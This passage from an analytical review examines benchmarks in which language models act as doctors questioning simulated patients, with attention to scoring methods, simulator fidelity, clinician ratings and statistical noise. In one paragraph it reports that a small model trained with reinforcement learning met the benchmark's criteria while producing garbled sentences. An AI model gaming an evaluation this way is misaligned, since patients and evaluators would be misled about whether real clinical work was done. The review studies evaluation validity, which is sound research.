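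Incomplete questioning is therefore a better explanation for the drop than an unreliable patient, at least in dermatology. The dermatologists judged that GPT-4 took a complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations, LLaMA in 51%, GPT-3.5 in 31% and Mistral in 9%. LLaMA took a complete history more often than GPT-3.5 but was worse at diagnosis, which suggests that models that are better at taking histories aren't always better at diagnosis.

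The lowest scores in the table probably understate the models' ability. Some of the public skin cases had more than one reasonable diagnosis once the answer options were removed, and the models did better on cases with only one. The dermatologists scored 86% with options and 87% without.

### Findings that a patient cannot supply

CRAFT-MD has no examiner agent. Some of its vignettes include examination findings and laboratory results, but Johri and colleagues told the doctor agent to ask about age, sex, symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history, and it could question only a simulated layperson. Missing test results may therefore explain some of the apparent failure of questioning.

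Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, gave GPT-4o 218 text-only questions from a neurosurgery question bank. When it had to name the diagnosis itself, GPT-4o scored 78.4% from the written case and 30.3% after talking only to the simulated patient. Adding an examiner to supply scans, laboratory results and examination findings raised the score to 61.8%, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

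Neurosurgery is an extreme case, since diagnosis there depends heavily on imaging and some patients can't speak. The experiment also changed two things at once, adding an examiner and telling the doctor agent how to request objective findings. Without an examiner, the agent had asked for such findings in only about a third of cases, although 73% of the questions contained them, so some of the improvement may have come from the new instructions.

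With answer options, GPT-4o scored 89.0% from the written case, 60.9% with the patient alone and 67.4% with the examiner. Most of the loss remained after the examiner was added, so missing results can't fully explain it.

Sangwon and colleagues also had ten neurosurgery residents question the same simulated patient and examiner. On eight questions, the residents got 70% right when they had to name the diagnosis, compared with 28% for GPT-4o, and they used fewer turns. A good questioner could evidently get enough information from the system to make the diagnosis. This is a useful control that needs only a few clinicians.

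### Examination scores as a guide to consultations

AgentClinic compares each model's accuracy on MedQA with its accuracy in consultations built from MedQA cases. In the journal version (*npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026), Schmidgall and colleagues call the examination score "only weakly predictive" of the consultation score, though in a figure caption they call it not predictive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% of the simulated patients correctly, GPT-4 51.6%, GPT-4o 34.2% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. GPT-4o scored slightly below the older GPT-3.5. In the worst cases, accuracy fell to less than a tenth of the examination score.

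The journal version of the study by Schmidgall and colleagues repeats the preprint's scores for seven general models unchanged, so these results are older than the publication date suggests. It adds four models adapted for medicine, the best of which scored 58.3%, and three physicians, who averaged 54%. The physicians' score has a margin of 28.5 points either way, so it is weak evidence of how doctors compare with the models.

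AgentClinic also removes MedQA's answer options, so its doctor agent has to name the disease. In CRAFT-MD, removing the options lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points on the written cases, with no conversation involved. A good part of AgentClinic's drop may therefore come from the missing options rather than from talking to a patient.

The turn limit accounts for some of the rest. The journal version also reports the drop in GPT-4's accuracy described earlier, from 52% with 20 turns to 25% with 10.

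Schmidgall and colleagues also read a sample of GPT-4's consultations and measured what share of the relevant facts in the original question it had obtained. The average was 67%, with 72% in the cases it diagnosed correctly and 63% in those it got wrong. They conclude that obtaining more complete information is a key factor in accuracy. The nine-point difference supports this, but it is small. Either a few decisive facts matter far more than the total, or many of the errors happened after GPT-4 had learned enough.

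### KlinikeBench and the complete encounter

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 much newer models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Clinicians from Canada and China wrote the 333 tasks. In each, the doctor agent questions a simulated patient and uses software tools to read records, order tests, prescribe or refer. The agent has 32 turns, including tool calls, and can speak to the patient in at most ten.

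A hidden scoring key lists the accepted diagnoses, the tools the doctor agent must use, any conditions on how it uses them, and the topics it must ask about. The typical task requires four topics and five tools. A topic counts only if the doctor agent raises it, so it gets no credit for facts that the patient volunteers. The main score is the share of tasks in which the model meets every requirement on its one attempt:

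pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ (Dᵢ × Wᵢ × Aᵢ × 1[Hᵢ = 1])

N is the number of tasks. For task i, D is 1 if the diagnosis is correct, W is 1 if the doctor agent used every required tool, and A is 1 if its actions met the conditions. Each is otherwise 0. H is the fraction of required topics the doctor agent asked about, and the last term is 1 only if H is 1. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one omission makes the task's score zero. If the traveller's key included contraception, a doctor agent that found her clot without asking about the pill would score the same as one that diagnosed pneumonia.

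The results for five of the models show how differently they can fail. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required tools used | Required topics covered | Every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 44.1 | 89.9 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 53.2 | 73.5 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 84.4 | 8.7 | 78.3 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 29.4 | 13.8 | 87.8 | 8.1 |
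| GLM-5.1 | 24.9 | 10.8 | 30.8 | 4.8 |

Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched its diagnostic accuracy. The 31 models averaged 73.6% for diagnosis but 13.4% for meeting every criterion. Tool use was usually the main obstacle. Opus 5 covered about nine tenths of the required topics but used all the required tools in fewer than half of the tasks.

The overall score is best read as agreement with the case author's idea of a complete assessment, and it does not show that Opus 5 mishandled 70% of its patients. The tool criterion checks only that the name of each required tool appears in the log, whether or not the tool returned anything useful, and some tools return default values or a message that no data is available. A model that reached the right diagnosis without calling every required tool would fail.

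A model can pass an evaluation without conducting a good consultation. Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on successful encounters and then with reinforcement learning. In one case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, the trained model met the reported criteria while producing garbled sentences.

Fang and colleagues also compared the consultation with a single prompt containing the patient's intake information. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 percentage points higher in the consultation, GPT-5.4-mini 8.7 and GPT-4o-mini 2.4. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% with the single prompt to 29.4% in the consultation, and the smaller DeepSeek-v4-flash fell from 64.2% to 18.0%.

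These gains don't contradict CRAFT-MD, because the two formats supplied different information. The prompt gave the main complaint, its severity and duration, and the patient's demographic details, history, medicines, allergies and family history. In the consultation, a doctor agent could also order tests and, in some tasks, read detailed findings. GPT-5.4 may therefore have improved because it had more evidence, rather than because conversation improved its reasoning. In CRAFT-MD, the written format supplied more, since the case contained everything the patient knew and the conversation could reveal only part of it. DeepSeek's losses are more surprising, because it did worse in the format that offered more information.

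### Telling a bad question from a bad inference

DeepSeek-v4-pro and GLM-5.1 had similarly poor diagnostic accuracy in KlinikeBench, but apparently for different reasons. GLM asked about fewer than a third of the required topics, so it often lacked basic history. DeepSeek asked about nearly as many as Claude Opus 5 but still usually gave the wrong diagnosis.

A list of required topics is a coarse measure because it records what the doctor agent asked, not what it learned. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) count individual facts instead. They used GPT-5-mini to break 1,000 cases from five existing datasets into single clinical facts, and divided these between a patient and an examiner. Their information coverage rate is the share of a case's relevant facts that the doctor agent uncovers. In the static version, the model receives all the patient information and examination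 results at once. Both formats therefore use the same case information, which makes the comparison fairer than KlinikeBench's.

Ten models, including GPT-5, were about 20% less successful on average when they had to collect the facts themselves than when they were given the full case, and the drop was larger for rare diseases. GPT-5-mini diagnosed better than DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.6 from the full case but worse in consultation, where it collected relatively few facts. The GPT-5 models diagnosed well from limited information. The Qwen2.5 models collected many facts but drew weaker conclusions from them. Larger Qwen models were better at diagnosis but barely better at collecting facts.

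Liao and colleagues found something similar in 2024. Longer conversations gave doctor agents more of the patient's information, but their diagnostic scores didn't consistently rise with it. The two were more closely linked for stronger models, such as GPT-4, which suggests that a model has to be reasonably good at diagnosis before extra facts help it much.

A more direct way to separate the two skills is to have one model conduct the interview and another make the diagnosis. In *Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question the same simulated patient for one to five rounds. They then had five models make a diagnosis from each interview. If one model's interviews lead to worse diagnoses no matter which model makes the diagnosis, the interviews are at fault.

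Claude's interviews led to relatively low accuracy with all five diagnosing models. o1-preview, the strongest of the five, diagnosed correctly from five-round interviews 43.9% of the time when Claude asked the questions, 48.1% when GPT-4o did and 50.0% when GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini was the weakest at diagnosis, so a test that used it both to interview and to diagnose would not have shown that it asked good questions.

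Liu and colleagues compare this to Liebig's law, the principle that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. Similarly, the diagnosis is limited by whichever is weaker, the interview or the diagnostician. The evidence fits, but "law" is a strong word for a pattern among three interviewers and five diagnosing models.

They also sorted the questions into four types: the main complaint, details of symptoms already mentioned, accompanying symptoms, and family or medical history. Interviewers tended to be less accurate when they asked a larger share of their questions about symptoms already mentioned. For example, an interviewer that asked the traveller five questions about exactly how her chest hurts would miss her calf, her flight and her pill.

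The ranking of interviewers may depend on the length of the interview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five-round interviews were the least useful here, but it had the best score in AgentClinic, where it had 20 turns and access to test results. It may need more turns to ask useful questions, or it may make up for weak questions by choosing tests well. The two studies also used different simulated patients, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

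*The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which different models made diagnoses from interviews conducted by one model. Models that were better at diagnosis were generally better at asking questions, but models with similar diagnostic ability differed widely in how well they questioned patients. Models specialised for medicine diagnosed well but were worse at questioning. Long and colleagues saw the same problem in Meditron3-8B, which lost more accuracy in consultation than the general model it was built from. Training on medical text may teach a model about diseases without teaching it how to question a patient to identify them.

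In *MeDxAgent*, one component of a single doctor agent asks the questions, and another proposes three possible diagnoses after each reply, with a confidence score for each. This separation let the designers change one component without changing the other's instructions. They developed the system with GPT-4o and tested it on 4,421 cases. With GPT-4o, the basic version diagnosed 47.1% of the cases correctly.

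Instructing the questioning component to establish age and sex first, and telling it how many turns it had left, raised accuracy to 51.7%. Showing it the current list of possible diagnoses had a much larger effect, which could be good or bad depending on the timing. Accuracy fell to 34.7% if it saw the list from the second turn, but was 52.8% if it had to wait until the tenth. The designers attribute this to anchoring: early guesses are often wrong, and a questioner that sees them too soon asks questions aimed at confirming them.

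Another change was to give the diagnosing component a written summary of the conversation instead of the transcript, which added about two points. Johri and colleagues found a similarly modest gain for GPT-4 with answer options.

A component that looked for gaps in the evidence led to far fewer questions the patient couldn't answer, but adding it alone lowered accuracy by about two points. It tended to collect more evidence for whichever disease already seemed most likely. This result is a good reason not to treat coverage as a substitute for accuracy.

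With all the additions together, the system reached 57.4%, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o with the complete case. Asking and diagnosing are not fully separate, because the consultation ends once the diagnosing component is 95% confident. An overconfident diagnosis therefore also cuts the questioning short, as happened with two of the additions when the designers tried them separately.

### The patient, the turn limit and the tools

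A model can score poorly because it questions or reasons poorly, but the test itself can also lower the score, for example when the simulated patient reveals too little. Long and colleagues built a simulated patient that uses at most two facts in each reply, and their cases from hospital records contain about 43 facts on average. With a limit of 16 turns, a doctor agent would need to ask nearly perfect questions to collect every fact, so low coverage in those cases is partly a result of the rules.

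The patient in *MeDxAgent* answers "I don't know" whenever the case description doesn't contain the answer. *MeDxAgent* suggests that the frequency of these replies helps explain the remaining performance gap between the consultation and the complete case. But a model reading the complete case doesn't have those facts either. The doctor agent does lose a turn with each such reply, so the effect should be greatest where turns are scarce. In KlinikeBench, too, changing the model that played the patient changed the scores, although the ranking of doctor agents stayed broadly similar.

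Fang and colleagues tested the turn limit on 50 tasks with five models. Raising it from the default to 45 steps increased Grok-4.7's overall pass rate from 22% to 50%. Its diagnostic accuracy stayed at 78%, while the share of tasks in which it used every required tool rose from 46% to 80%. The default limit had apparently kept Grok from completing the required steps but did not prevent it from finding the diagnosis. With no limit, its pass rate was only 30%, so allowing more steps did not reliably help. The changes for the other four models were small enough to be due to chance.

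In AgentClinic, by contrast, halving the number of turns halved diagnostic accuracy. A limit on turns may only prevent a thorough assessment, but it can prevent a diagnosis if it is tight enough.

Skipping required tools doesn't by itself prevent a correct diagnosis in KlinikeBench. DeepSeek-v4-pro, whose performance collapsed, used all the required tools in only 13.8% of tasks, but GPT-5.3-codex did so even less often and still diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly. DeepSeek may have lost track of what the patient told it, misread the test results or had trouble managing the consultation. Giving its transcripts to another model, as Liu and colleagues did with their interviews, would help to narrow down the cause. If the other model could diagnose the patients from the transcripts, DeepSeek's questions would not be the problem.

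## Checking simulated patients by case fidelity and expert rating

A simulated patient that gives bad answers can distort a doctor agent's score, so researchers also check the patient. They ask whether its answers match the case file and whether it talks like a patient. It can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose the doctor agent asks the traveller about her legs. The reply "sore left calf, contraceptive pill" matches her file, but a real patient wouldn't talk that way. She would sound more natural saying that she twisted her ankle running for a bus, but that invented injury would point the doctor agent towards the wrong diagnosis.

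Fidelity is easier to measure than realism because researchers can compare the simulated patient's answers with a written record. Realism is a matter of opinion, and researchers usually ask clinicians to judge it.

### Word overlap and keywords

Liao and colleagues designed a fidelity test for their state-aware simulator, which classifies each of the doctor agent's messages before replying. They took 50 real hospital cases and had GPT-4 play both doctor and patient in ten rounds of conversation for each. Human reviewers then corrected the answers and question categories, leaving 4,000 test questions. The simulator reads the conversation so far and answers the next question, and software scores its answer on six measures.

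| Measure | When it applies | What the patient should do | What the software calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The record contains the answer | Give the whole answer | Share of the words in the correct passage that appear in the reply |
| Passive | The record contains the answer | Add nothing else | Share of the reply's words found anywhere in the record, minus the share found in the correct passage |
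| Cautious | The record has no answer | Reveal nothing from the record | Share of the reply's words found in the record |
| Honest | The record has no answer | Say no | Whether the reply contains a word from a list of negatives |
| Guidance | The message is too vague | Ask for something more specific | Whether the reply contains a word from a second list |
| Focus | The message is off topic or requests a physical action | Bring the doctor back to the online consultation | Whether the reply contains a word from a third list |

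A few invented replies show how the first two measures work. Suppose the doctor agent asks the traveller whether either leg is sore, and the correct passage in her record is "sore left calf".

| Reply | Accurate | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| "My left calf is sore." | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 − 3/5 = 0 |
| "My left calf is sore and I take the contraceptive pill." | 3/3 = 1.00 | 5/11 − 3/11 = 0.18 |
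| "The back of my lower leg aches." | 0/3 = 0 | 0/7 − 0/7 = 0 |

The second reply answers the question fully but also volunteers information about her pill, which the extra-information figure captures. The third reply is true and sounds the most like a patient, yet it scores zero for accuracy because it shares no words with the record. This scoring is awkward for a test of simulated patients, which are supposed to use everyday language. It also favours Liao and colleagues' own simulator, which copies the relevant passage from the record before writing its reply.

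The published formulas for two of the measures don't match their descriptions. A low "passive" score is supposed to mean that the patient says too much, but the formula gives such a patient a high score. The "cautious" measure is meant for questions the record can't answer, but its formula counts the questions the record can answer. These may only be misprints, but anyone who reuses the measures would need to correct the formulas first.

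The keyword measures are cruder because they can detect a denial but can't check whether the rest of the answer is true. If the list of negatives includes "no", a traveller who answers a question about coughing up blood with "No, but I had a fever last night" is counted as honest, even though she invented the fever.

Liao and colleagues also had people play the patient and scored them on the same measures. Their simulator came closer to the human scores than the other simulators did, and it improved on plain GPT-4 on every measure. It was slightly worse than people at classifying the doctor's messages. Its scores also varied less than the human scores as the conversation got longer. Liao and colleagues count this as a strength, which it is if the aim is to give every doctor agent the same patient, but less clearly so if the aim is to imitate people, whose performance evidently varies.

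The people in this comparison also worked from a record, so the result shows that the simulator handles a script much as a human role-player would, but not how either compares with someone who is actually ill.

### Answerable questions, unanswerable questions and absent symptoms

*MedRoundsQA* compared GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-Chat to choose one model to play the patient in all its main experiments. Each model generated 100 dialogues, or 600 turns, with a fixed doctor model. The paper scored every turn as a hit or a miss under three rules. If the record contains the answer, the patient's reply must agree with it. If the record doesn't contain the answer, the patient must say that it doesn't know. If the doctor asks about a symptom that the record doesn't mention, the patient must say no.

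The traveller's record shows that she has never smoked. It has no entry for family history or coughing up blood. Some made-up example replies would score as follows.

| Question | Reply | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Have you travelled recently?" | "I had a 13-hour flight four days ago." | Hit | Agrees with the record |
| "Have you travelled recently?" | "Yes, a long flight. My calf's been sore since, and I'm on the pill." | Hit | Agrees with the record, though she has said far more than the doctor asked |
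| "Do you smoke?" | "Just a few a day." | Miss | Contradicts the record |
| "Has anyone in your family had a blood clot?" | "I don't know." | Hit | The record has no answer |
| "Has anyone in your family had a blood clot?" | "No, nobody." | Miss | She has made up an answer |
| "Have you coughed up any blood?" | "No." | Hit | The record doesn't mention the symptom |
| "Have you coughed up any blood?" | "I'm not sure about that." | Miss | The rule requires a denial |

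This is a better test of truthfulness than word overlap, because a patient can get credit for answering in its own words. But it doesn't penalize oversharing. A patient that recited its whole record in reply to every answerable question would get full marks, even though this would make diagnosis very easy for the doctor agent.

In the last row, the test conflicts with the patient's instructions. The published prompt instructs the patient to say "I am not sure about that" when the doctor asks about a symptom missing from the record, but the test counts only "No" as correct. A model that followed its prompt would therefore lose marks that it could gain by answering "No". Some of the difference between the three candidates may reflect how readily each one denies symptoms rather than how closely it keeps to the record.

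The designers chose DeepSeek-Chat because it came first or nearly first with each of three doctor models. Testing with several doctor models was sensible, since a simulated patient might respond well to one model's style of questioning and badly to another's. But the test dialogues averaged only six turns, while consultations in the main experiment can run to 20. A simulated patient that forgets or contradicts what it said ten turns earlier could do well in the test and still cause problems in the benchmark.

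### Checking one sentence at a time

Kyung and colleagues check replies sentence by sentence in PatientSim, which simulates patients arriving at an emergency department. Each patient has a profile of 24 items drawn from hospital records. A language model first sorts the sentences in the patient's reply into types, such as politeness, emotion, questions and information. It then identifies which profile items a sentence mentions, and labels the sentence as following from each item, contradicting it or doing neither. If the sentence contains information that isn't in the profile, the model rates the plausibility of that information from 1 to 4.

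Suppose the traveller says: "I'm really frightened. My left calf is sore. My mother had a clot in her leg once." The first sentence expresses emotion and needs no support from the file. The second follows from her profile. The third is new information, and raters would probably find it highly plausible, since clots are common and sometimes run in families.

The third sentence is also the most dangerous for a test of diagnosis. A family history of clots should make a doctor more suspicious of pulmonary embolism, so the patient has invented evidence for the correct answer. An absurd invention would be easy to spot. Plausibility is a reasonable standard for a patient used in teaching, where a student benefits from a full conversation. When comparing doctor agents, it would be safer to also check whether the invented fact makes the reference diagnosis more or less likely.

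### Clinicians' ratings of realism

Schmidgall and colleagues report in their preprint that three clinicians read 20 dialogues from AgentClinic and rated the patient's realism 6.7 out of 10 on average. The clinicians found the patient too wordy and complained that it repeated the doctor's question. The repetition is mostly harmless, but a wordy patient may give the doctor agent facts that a terser one would leave out.

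The score of 6.7 is hard to interpret by itself. It would be easier to interpret if the same clinicians had also rated transcripts of real consultations without knowing which were real and which were simulated. Their complaints are more informative than the score because a designer can act on them.

Kyung and colleagues obtained a much higher score for PatientSim, averaging 3.89 across six criteria on a scale from 1 to 4. Four clinicians held 108 conversations with the simulator and rated it themselves, which is a tougher check than reading someone else's transcript. A score this close to the maximum leaves little room to show that one version of the simulator is better than another.

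Most of the statements the clinicians rated are about the patient's persona. PatientSim has 37 personas: 36 combinations of six personalities, three levels of English and two levels of memory, and one highly confused patient. The clinicians judged, for example, whether a patient's vocabulary suited its assigned level of English. They had to know that level to judge this, which may have made them more likely to perceive it. A high rating on such a statement shows that the model can follow an instruction to sound impatient or forgetful. Only one of the published statements is directly about whether the patient communicated as the clinician would expect a real emergency patient to.

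KlinikeBench reports a larger study by Fang and colleagues, in which 30 clinicians each rated the same 50 conversations. In 35, a clinician had questioned the simulated patient. The other 15, from the MTS-Dialog dataset, served as a comparison group. The clinicians saw the conversations mixed together without labels and rated three qualities from 1 to 5, where 5 meant indistinguishable from a real patient.

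| Quality | Simulated patient | MTS-Dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals its history progressively | 3.69 | 3.43 |
| Emotionally appropriate | 3.50 | 3.31 |
| Human-like | 3.76 | 3.45 |

The simulated patient scored higher on all three. Eight trained annotators with medical backgrounds wrote the conversations in MTS-Dialog from real clinical notes, although Fang and colleagues describe the conversations as real. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Empirical Study of Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Encounters* that they created the dataset to avoid publishing private consultations. The scores therefore don't show that clinicians found the simulated patient more human than real patients.

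The annotators worked from one section of a note at a time, such as the history of the present illness, and could add plausible details where the note was thin. Half of the conversations in the dataset have six turns or fewer. A patient in a short exchange about one section has little chance to reveal a history gradually, so the comparison in the first row of the table is hardly fair. The study supports only the conclusion that clinicians preferred KlinikeBench's simulated patients to patients that annotators had invented for another purpose.

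The difference is also less certain than the clinicians' 450 ratings of each quality would suggest, because the ratings for MTS-Dialog all cover the same 15 conversations. If five of those conversations had scored one point higher for human-likeness, the gap would have disappeared. The ratings also show how the simulated patients behave when the questions are good, because a clinician asked them, whereas in the benchmark the questions come from 31 language models.

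Ben Abacha and colleagues had already mixed 52 of their invented conversations from MTS-Dialog with 52 excerpts from recorded consultations and asked a medical expert to label each as real or synthetic. The expert recognised 47 of the 52 invented conversations. Fang and colleagues therefore took their references from a dataset that an experienced reader could usually identify as artificial.

The same expert labelled 22 of the 52 real conversations as synthetic. The expert's reasons included speech that was clear and to the point, abrupt changes of subject, and colloquial language. The real conversations had more interruptions and verbal stumbles on average, with about 1.8 stumbles per conversation against 0.6 in the synthetic ones, but many real patients evidently spoke more smoothly than the expert expected.

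That finding is a problem for every study in which clinicians rate realism. Clinicians compare the simulated patient with their own idea of how patients talk, which may be wrong. Designers who adjust a simulator until clinicians approve of it could end up with patients who hesitate where clinicians expect them to, and lose the brisk, orderly patients who also come to clinics.

### Agreement between raters and with model judges

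If clinicians have different ideas of a realistic patient, their average rating depends heavily on which clinicians the researchers asked. Suppose physicians compare a new simulator with an older one in 41 dialogues, and prefer the new one in 19, the old one in 10 and neither in the other 12. These results are much weaker evidence for the new simulator if the agreement between the physicians is only 0.06.

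Researchers usually correct agreement for chance, since two people who guess at random will sometimes give the same answer. The most familiar measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the proportion of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. If two physicians would agree on 36% of dialogues by chance, a value of 0.06 on such a scale means that they actually agreed on about 40%.

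The lead could also be luck. If the two simulators were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 29 dialogues with a preference would occur by chance about one time in seven. The new simulator may well be better, but the physicians' preferences are weak evidence for it. Adding more dialogues would make the result more precise but wouldn't settle what the physicians disagree about. Asking narrower questions, such as whether the patient volunteered something nobody had asked about, would probably help more.

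In the KlinikeBench study, individual ratings had standard deviations of about one point on the five-point scale. This spread comes from differences between conversations as well as between clinicians, so it doesn't show how much the clinicians agreed. The gap in ratings between the two sources of conversation was at most 0.31 points, which is small compared with the spread.

Raters agree much more when there is a definite answer to check. MedRoundsQA had three resident physicians decide whether the doctor agent's diagnosis was correct in 300 dialogues. It used 100 of these to settle the instructions for a model judge, then tested the judge on the other 200 without further changes. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict 88 to 90% of the time, with a kappa of roughly 0.70 to 0.80. This is good evidence for using GPT-4o to grade diagnoses, but not for using it to grade realism, which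 has no reference answer and on which the experts themselves may disagree.

Liao and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about using models to judge conversations. Medical students and laypeople compared pairs of consultations by different doctor agents, and GPT-4 made the same comparisons. GPT-4's preferences correlated well with the human ones overall, but less well when both doctor agents were strong commercial models. Such a judge is of limited use when the models under test are all fairly good.

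Of the automatic measures that Liao and colleagues tried, low repetition in the conversation correlated most closely with human preference, and diagnostic accuracy correlated least. The raters were judging doctor agents, but there is little reason to think that fluent writing would influence them less when judging patients.

Capable model judges can also disagree. Fang and colleagues gave the same finished transcripts from eight doctor agents to four judge models, which decided whether the agent had asked about each required topic. GPT-6-astra came first or tied for first under three of the judges. Claude Opus 5.5 came first under the fourth, Gemini-3.5-flash. The overall order changed little, but the choice of judge affected which model came first, even though the judges were deciding a factual question.

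### Why a faithful and plausible patient can still give wrong scores

A simulated patient can give only true answers, in a manner any clinician would accept, and still make a doctor agent look better or worse than it is. The effect depends largely on which facts the patient gives first. MedRoundsQA gives the same record to simulated patients with different levels of education, and doctor agents' diagnoses were about 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate for the least educated patients than for the most educated.

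In one of its examples, two simulated patients have the same record of heart failure but differ in medical knowledge. The less informed patient talks about having eaten too much salt, and the doctor agent looks for a stomach complaint. The better-informed patient mentions rapid weight gain and swelling, and the doctor agent then asks about breathlessness when lying down, which leads to the right diagnosis. Both patients are believable, and neither has said anything untrue. A benchmark that used only the better-informed patient would overestimate how well the doctor agent diagnoses patients who know less.

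Average fidelity can also hide the errors that matter. Suppose a simulated patient answers 95% of questions correctly and its errors are independent of each other. Over 20 questions, the chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Most of the mistakes will be harmless, because most questions in a consultation are irrelevant to the diagnosis. But if a traveller denies having been on a flight, that one wrong answer may be enough to make the model miss the diagnosis, and it counts no more in the fidelity score than a wrong answer about hay fever. Fidelity tests would be more useful if they reported accuracy separately for the few facts that distinguish the correct diagnosis from the main alternatives.

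A simulated patient may also face different questions when it is checked than when it is used to test a model. Liao and colleagues found that many of the doctor agents' opening questions were too vague to answer, and that weaker models kept asking vague questions for longer. The dermatologists in Johri and colleagues' study saw incomplete answers mostly when the patient was asked several questions at once. A patient that answers a clinician's clear questions perfectly may therefore do worse with models that ask poor ones. Those models' scores would then fall because of both their bad questions and the patient's bad answers.

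A more direct check is to see whether doctors can diagnose the simulated patient, as Sangwon and colleagues did in neurosurgery. In MedRoundsQA, three resident physicians worked through 60 difficult cases with the same simulated patient and 20-turn limit as the models. The residents diagnosed 48% correctly on average, using about seven turns, while five models averaged 27%, using about twelve.

The cases that the residents missed are hard to interpret, because the simulated patient may have left out or garbled something important, or the cases may have been too difficult. Giving other residents the complete written records of the same 60 cases would help to distinguish these explanations.

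## Experiments that change the patient and keep the doctor fixed

The most direct way to find out how much a simulated patient affects a doctor agent's score is to keep the doctor agent and the cases the same and change only the patient. Researchers either have a different language model play the patient or tell the same model to behave differently. If the score changes, part of it depended on the patient.

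As in the experiments with written cases, a lower score may mean that the doctor agent lacked a fact or that it misjudged one it had.

### Changing the model that plays the patient

Schmidgall and colleagues had GPT-4 diagnose AgentClinic's cases with three models playing the patient. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly with a GPT-4 patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral-8x7B. Reading the dialogues, they noticed that the GPT-3.5 patient was more likely to repeat the doctor's question back, while the GPT-4 patient was more likely to reveal additional symptoms. If this explains the gap, the GPT-4 patient made diagnosis easier partly by volunteering too much, which is a fault in a test of how well the doctor asks questions.

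The gap may also be chance. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of cases to another, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion of correct diagnoses and n is the number of cases. For 52% of AgentClinic's 215 cases, this gives 3.4 percentage points, close to the 3.3 that Schmidgall and colleagues report. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.8 points if they are independent. The four-point gap is smaller than that, and the six-point gap is only slightly larger.

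Using the same cases with each patient should make the comparison more precise, because a hard case tends to be hard whoever plays the patient. How much more precise depends on how many individual diagnoses changed, which the overall percentages don't show.

*MedRoundsQA* reports a similar test on 100 cases with GPT-4o as the doctor agent. GPT-4o scored 30% with a DeepSeek patient, 31% with a GPT-4o patient and 29% with a Claude patient. The paper concludes that the choice of patient model matters little, but the test could easily have missed a gap as large as AgentClinic's. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. If changing the patient model altered the outcome in 20 of the 100 cases, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, even when the scores are compared case by case.

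There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in *MedRoundsQA*. Its patient can use only what is in a structured record, and the doctor agent gets the examination findings separately in a short chart note, so changing the patient leaves much of the evidence unchanged. In the main experiment, GPT-4o also asked for little and elicited only about 10% of the available items in the record, so the patient had few chances to help or mislead it.

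Fang and colleagues tested many more combinations in KlinikeBench. Eight doctor agents each attempted 50 tasks with different models playing the patient. The main comparison shows four patient models, and the full results cover eleven. Each score is the percentage of tasks in which the doctor agent met every criterion, so it doesn't measure diagnosis alone. The table shows five of the doctor agents with five of the patient models, and each doctor agent's average over all eleven.

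| Patient model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6-astra | Grok-4.7 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 26 | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 26 | 26 | 30 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34 | 34 | 28 | 26 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34 | 28 | 30 | 36 | 20 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 28 | 36.2 | 34 | 32 | 18 |
| Average of all eleven | 30.6 | 30.6 | 29.8 | 29.8 | 16.5 |

Four doctor agents come first, or tie for first, with at least one patient. Their averages are less than a percentage point apart, so small changes are enough to reorder them. Larger differences are much more stable. Five doctor agents average between 24% and 31%, and three average between 13% and 17%. With ten of the eleven patients, none of the weaker three outscores any of the stronger five.

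With 50 tasks, each task is worth two points, and a score of 30% has a standard error of 6.5 points. Each doctor agent's highest and lowest scores across the eleven patients differ by 8 to 18 points. Chance alone could produce differences this large.

Scores in Fang and colleagues' experiments seem to vary from run to run. Their turn-limit experiment used five of the doctor agents from the patient comparison, with GPT-5.4-mini as the patient. With the default limit, Opus 5 scored 34% and Sonnet 5 scored 20%, compared with 24% and 8% in the patient comparison under what appear to be the same conditions.

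These differences affect whether GPT-5.4-mini seems to be a difficult patient. In the patient comparison, the five doctor agents averaged 20.4% with it and 25.0% with the other ten patients, so it looks unusually difficult. In the turn-limit experiment, the same five averaged 24.8% with it, which would make it an ordinary patient. Researchers therefore need to repeat the consultations with each patient before attributing a difference to the patient model.

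PULSE-CARE, a 2026 audit of simulated-patient evaluations by Dutta, Mishra and colleagues, had a less reassuring result. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, report that the audit found scores changed substantially when the patient simulator changed. They take this to mean that a score is valid only for the simulator that produced it. They describe the result in one sentence without figures, so we can't tell from their account how large the effect is or whether the ranking changed too.

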